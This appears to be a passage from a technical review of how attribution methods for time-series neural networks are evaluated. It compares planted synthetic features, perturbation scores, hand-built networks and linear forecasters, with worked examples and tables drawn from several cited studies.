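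Lowering $t$ through every score in the attribution traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under this curve, AUC-PR, summarises the whole ranking. A random ranking has an expected area about equal to the prevalence, which is the share of the series that the feature fills, so a long feature makes every attribution look better. Baer and colleagues therefore normalise the area:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \text{Prevalence}}{1 - \text{Prevalence}}$$

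A normalised area of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and a negative value is worse than random. An area of 0.6 is normalised to 0.33 when the feature fills 40 per cent of the series and to 0.50 when it fills 20 per cent.

This measure can also wrongly pass an attribution when many scores are tied. Suppose a feature fills 60 of 150 points, and an attribution gives one of those 60 a positive score and every other point zero. The curve then has only two measured points, and the straight line between them gives a normalised area of about 0.51. Breaking the ties with tiny random numbers lowers the expected area to about 0.04. Attributions of deep networks seldom contain exact ties, but methods that set most scores to zero can get an inflated area.

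### Planted answers and perturbation scores by class

After finding that perturbation scores on real data differ between classes, the same group used synthetic data to look for the cause. Each series has 150 time steps of random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus one feature at a random position. The feature is a constant level, a bell-shaped pulse, a sine wave that repeats every ten steps, or a ramp that rises from zero. In each dataset, both classes contain the same shape. In four datasets, the feature lasts 60 steps and has an amplitude of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the other four, the amplitude is always 2, and the feature lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

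Baer and colleagues trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on 1,000 series from each dataset and used the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion to explain the networks' predictions for 300 others. Both networks classified at least 90 per cent of the test series correctly, except that InceptionTime reached only 72 per cent on pulses of different amplitude. To compute the degradation score, the researchers replaced points one at a time with zeros or random noise until they had replaced as many points as the feature contained.

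The table gives the normalised area, averaged over both networks and all three methods from the published values.

| Feature | Amplitude 1 (class 0) | Amplitude 2 (class 1) | 30 steps (class 0) | 60 steps (class 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Sine wave | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Ramp | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The explanations overlapped more with the planted feature for class 1 than for class 0 in seven of the eight datasets, all except the one with 30-step and 60-step levels. The perturbation test's degradation score was better for class 0 in six of the eight. Someone who had only the perturbation test would usually conclude that the explanations were better for the class where they overlapped less with the feature.

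The two scores were also only weakly correlated within each class, with Spearman correlations ranging from -0.18 for the weaker sine waves to 0.29 for the longer ones. Even at 0.29, the series with the higher degradation score would have the better overlap in only about 60 per cent of randomly chosen pairs.

The direction of the reversal is puzzling. Overwriting part of a strong or long feature leaves a weaker or shorter one, which should make a class 1 series look more like class 0. Overwriting part of a class 0 feature should move the series even further from class 1. A score that measured only the loss of the feature should therefore favour class 1, as the planted answer does. Perhaps the overwritten stretches pushed the networks' outputs towards class 1, but the experiment did not test this.

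These main results average over the three attribution methods. They show that the scores disagree about classes and individual series, but they are weaker evidence that a perturbation test would choose the wrong method. The earlier benchmark by Ismail's group did include such a case, a TCN for which three methods ranked in opposite orders on the two criteria.

### When the network uses something else

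Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that comparisons with planted features assume the model has learned to use all of those features and no others, which is not guaranteed.

This can matter a lot for level shifts. Suppose a network recognises a 60-point level shift in a 150-point series only by its two edges. An attribution that marks three points just inside each edge, and gives all others small random scores, describes the network correctly but gets a normalised area of only about 0.19. If half of the six marked points lie just outside the feature, as they might for a filter that subtracts neighbouring values, the area is about 0.02. The averages for level shifts in the table are about as low. Baer and colleagues suspect that the attributions focused on the points where the level changed.

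But edges alone cannot explain the reversal. On the two level-shift datasets, the planted and perturbation scores were both low, the gaps between classes were small, and the two approaches roughly agreed. The conflict comes mainly from the other shapes.

For those shapes, the mask may leave out some of the evidence for class 0. A 30-step sine wave stops sooner than a 60-step one, so the quiet background after it is informative, but the mask excludes it. A network might also detect only strong waves and assign everything else to class 0, in which case no particular moment supports that answer. In both cases, even a faithful attribution would overlap less with the feature in class 0. Baer and colleagues interpret the gap between classes as a difference in how well the attribution methods perform, but it may accurately reflect what the networks do.

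Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, gives the usual defence of planted features. If the feature is the only difference between the classes and the network is highly accurate, the network probably relies on it. High accuracy rules out a network that ignores the feature, but one that uses only the feature's edges could be just as accurate. Baer also warns that the defence fails when the generator introduces other differences between the classes, because the network may learn those instead.

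Rescaling may have created such a shortcut in the 2025 experiment. Baer and colleagues standardised the series after adding the features. If they did this separately for each series, the background noise would have shrunk more in series with a stronger feature. For the 60-step sine waves, the standard deviation of the background would be 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. Someone who knew which 90 points were background could identify the class from their spread alone about nine times in ten. The networks may not have used this difference, but if one did, a faithful attribution would mark points outside the mask.

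The experiment therefore can't establish how often the perturbation score is wrong about faithfulness. It is better evidence that an attribution can have a high degradation score without locating the pattern that separates the classes. This holds whether or not the networks used the whole feature, and it matters to an engineer who wants to find the fault in a recording.

Baer and colleagues concede much of this. They assume that a good attribution covers the whole planted feature, but a network may legitimately rely on a few change points or on patterns that nobody designed. Scoring the attribution against the planted feature would then underestimate its quality. They also tested only simple single-channel series, two convolutional networks and three general-purpose methods.

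### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues respond to their own objection by designing both the data and the network, and setting the network's weights by hand. They use this controlled environment as a sanity check, reasoning that a method unfaithful there may also be unreliable elsewhere.

For recurrent networks, *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes four LSTMs with hand-set weights that classify strings of symbols by simple formal rules, without error. One design keeps a count in its memory, and another tracks which of a fixed set of states the string has reached. Although the networks' behaviour was completely transparent, all five attribution methods in the study produced wrong heatmaps for them. The networks process symbols rather than sensor readings, but they do so one step at a time, as they would with measurements. Kechris and colleagues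 hand-built a comparable convolutional network for time series, which separates slow waves from fast ones.

Researchers can use networks like these to measure the error rate of a test as well as the quality of an attribution method. They give the test the correct explanation and every possible wrong one, then count how many pass. For example, a recurrent network might add up its inputs, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, and output 1 if the final total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the series contains five values of +1 and two of -1, the total is 3 and the output is 1. A correct signed ranking puts all five positive values above the two negative ones.

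There are 21 ways to arrange the positive and negative values in a ranking, and one is correct. Suppose the researcher overwrites three points from each end of the ranking with zeros. If the top three are all positive, the total falls to zero at the third step and the output changes to 0. For these rankings, overwriting from the bottom never changes the output, so their degradation score is 0.33, the highest possible. The correct arrangement and 5 of the 20 wrong ones get this score and pass the test, a false-pass rate of 25 per cent.

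If the same network outputs the total instead of a yes or no, only the correct arrangement gets the highest score, and the false-pass rate drops to zero. The series, the explanations and the test procedure are the same in both cases. An error rate measured on one hand-built network may therefore not apply to another, or to large trained networks, which differ from both.

### Linear forecasters and edge-by-edge tests

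Linear forecasting models also have known weights and are closer to models in everyday use. An autoregressive model forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, and a vector autoregressive model does this for several variables at once. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes representing such a model as a graph, with an edge from each past value to every forecast it directly affects. A researcher can also turn an attribution into a graph by drawing an edge wherever the attribution score exceeds a cut-off.

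The structural Hamming distance counts the edges on which the two graphs differ. Suppose a model forecasts temperature from the latest temperature and the pressure three steps earlier, but an attribution marks the latest temperature and the latest pressure. The attribution has one false edge, from the latest pressure, and misses one real edge, from the earlier pressure, so the distance is 2.

The researcher can also test the edges one by one, checking whether each past value is still statistically related to the forecast once all the other inputs are known. According to the paper, if the model is too complex for anyone to read off its edges, the researcher can use the graph that generated the data instead, but the result then mixes errors in what the model learned with errors in the explanation. Planted features have the same problem.

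Taking the other inputs into account matters because neighbouring values are usually correlated. Suppose $x_2$ is half of $x_1$ plus random noise. One model forecasts $x_2$ and another forecasts $x_2 - x_1$. Given only $x_1$, the expected forecasts are $0.5x_1$ and $-0.5x_1$, so $x_1$ seems to influence both equally strongly, although the first model never uses it.

The paper applies eleven attribution methods to three models with two inputs:

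$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

The first model ignores $x_1$ and the second uses it. For the third model, the data always satisfy $x_2 = \delta x_1$, so the bracket is zero and the model makes the same forecasts as $f_1$. For $f_3$, the paper therefore counts any score for $x_1$ as an error. The table gives the scores for $x_1$ from seven methods; the other four showed the same patterns. ShapTime and TS-MULE adapt SHAP and LIME to time series. Dynamask learns which points to mask, and FIT replaces a missing value with a draw from a learned model of the data.

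| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0, according to the paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only Dynamask gets all three models right, and its success with $f_2$ depends on a score of 0.01. The same score counts as an error for TS-MULE with $f_1$. A cut-off of 0.02 would reverse both verdicts.

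The first two columns are hard to dispute, but the third depends on what it means for a model to use an input. Changing $x_1$ alone changes the forecast of $f_3$, so the gradient correctly describes the function. The paper requires models that agree on all the data to get the same attribution. In the dataset where points 40 and 90 always match, this rule applies even if one model reads only point 40 and the other reads only point 90. If a faithful explanation must reflect what the model relied on, the rule is wrong and the nonzero scores for $f_3$ are correct.

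The paper's other criteria also conflict with its answer for $f_3$. For real data, it proposes changing an input that the explanation leaves unmarked, holding the rest fixed, and checking that the forecast stays the same. An explanation of $f_3$ that leaves $x_1$ unmarked would fail this check, although the paper treats that explanation as correct. The edge test has a different problem. In these data, $x_1$ determines $x_2$ exactly, so $x_2$ adds no information once $x_1$ is known. The test therefore removes the edge from $x_2$ even in $f_1 = \beta x_2$, where $x_2$ is the only input the model uses.

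Researchers who know a model's weights therefore know what it computes, but they still have to choose a definition of reliance before they can judge an explanation. The choice matters most when inputs determine one another exactly. When inputs are only noisily correlated, as in the data for $f_2$, the model uses $x_1$ under both definitions.

### Synthetic benchmarks in 2026

Planted features are still the usual source of known answers. Baer wrote xaitimesynth, a free Python package, because researchers kept writing their own generators from scratch. Users choose a background, such as random noise or a seasonal cycle, and a feature for each class. The package adds them together, records the feature's location in a mask and scores attributions against that mask. It doesn't compute attributions or run perturbation tests, so users need other software for those.

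The package offers eight measures of overlap, which can give very different results. Suppose a feature fills 30 of 100 points. An attribution gives a score of 70 to one point inside the feature, 1 to each of 30 points outside it, and 0 to the rest. Relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total score inside the feature, is 70 per cent. Relevance rank accuracy, the share of the 30 highest-ranked points that lie inside the feature, is 3 per cent. The Pointing Game checks only whether the highest score falls inside the feature, so the attribution passes.

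Some recent benchmarks add patterns that compete with the real evidence. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which proposes an interpretable classifier, uses synthetic series with four channels and 128 time steps. The class depends on one or two planted patterns of 16 steps, and the four datasets differ in what competes with them. The evaluation includes only series that the network classified correctly. This excludes cases where the network missed the evidence, but a correct classification does not prove that it used the planted pattern. For real data, *AnchorMoE* relies on a retraining test that keeps the top 20 per cent of time steps. Oublal and colleagues report areas under the precision-recall curve for two synthetic datasets and a perturbation score for real data.

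*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to forecasting. Its model, IB-Forecast, first removes the average level, scale and daily cycle from a series. It then selects a few short patches of what remains and bases the rest of the forecast on those alone, so the selected patches serve as its explanation. Each synthetic series has four channels, with 96 past steps and 24 future steps. About half the channels contain an event that affects the future, either a six-step pulse or a 24-step ramp. A third version adds a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the channel. The copy helps predict the future, but the mask excludes it as a decoy.

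The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted point ranks above a randomly chosen other point. PatchDecomp is another forecasting model that supplies its own explanation. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and ExtremalMask explain IB-Forecast. ExtremalMask does this by learning a mask for each series.

| Explanation | Pulse | Pulse and decoy | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
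| PatchDecomp's own | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.566 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 |
| Random | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 |

The decoy results show that a faithful explanation can score badly against a planted answer. Zheng and colleagues say that PatchDecomp's score fell because the model used the decoy. If so, an explanation that marks the decoy is right about the model, even though the mask counts it as wrong. IB-Forecast also used the decoy when they lowered its penalty on using information from 0.1, the benchmark value, to 0.02. Its AUROC fell from about 0.88 to between 0.09 and 0.36, although its explanation correctly showed that the model had selected the decoy. They used 0.02 for all but one of their real datasets, so the good result at 0.1 is weak evidence about the models they trained on real data.

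The ramp has the same problem as the level shift. The future depends on how far the ramp rises, which a model can infer from fewer than 24 steps. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask covers more than the necessary evidence and that this lowers every method's recall.

They also built the benchmark on their model's assumptions. The synthetic series consist of a level, a scale, a daily cycle and brief deviations, the components that IB-Forecast separates. The model's patches are six steps long, as are the pulses. PatchDecomp, by contrast, was not given the point in the daily cycle where each series began, though it could have inferred this from the four cycles in every series. It still forecast the pulse data with roughly half the error of IB-Forecast, so the more accurate model got the lower explanation score.

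Zheng and colleagues regard these results as support for their perturbation test on real data, but the rankings from that test and from the planted pulses agree only in part. On hourly transformer data, as on the pulses, IB-Forecast's own explanation ranked first and occlusion was the best of the other methods that explain the same model. But ExtremalMask scored 0.29 on the perturbation test, far below Integrated Gradients at 0.57, although it ranked higher on the pulses. Another mismatch is that Integrated Gradients beat occlusion on weather data. The two comparisons use different models and data, so these mismatches don't prove the perturbation test wrong. Running it on the synthetic series as well would have been a much more direct check.

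Kim and Park are unusually open about how their synthetic test may favour their own method, GroupSegment-SHAP. Each series has 12 variables, divided into four groups, and 100 time steps, divided into five stretches. One or two planted blocks, each combining a group with a stretch, determine the target. Kim and Park note that their method looks for this same structure. They measured overlap by dividing the number of cells in both the explanation and the planted block by the number in either. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, 24.4 per cent above SequenceSHAP at 0.324. The other four methods scored between 0.080 and 0.085.

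If all groups and stretches are equally large, a planted block covers 3 variables for 20 steps, or 60 cells. A method such as TimeSHAP scores whole time steps, so even if it finds exactly the right 20 steps, it marks all 12 variables there, or 240 cells. Its overlap with the planted block therefore cannot exceed 0.25. Part of the gap between the methods comes from the shape of explanation each can produce.

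The deletion test and the planted blocks also ranked TSHAP and SequenceSHAP differently. TSHAP beat SequenceSHAP in the deletion test on the transformer data, but SequenceSHAP's overlap with the planted blocks in the synthetic data was nearly four times as high as TSHAP's. TSHAP works with windows of time and does not separate groups of variables, so it would do badly on the planted blocks even if it identified the right moments.
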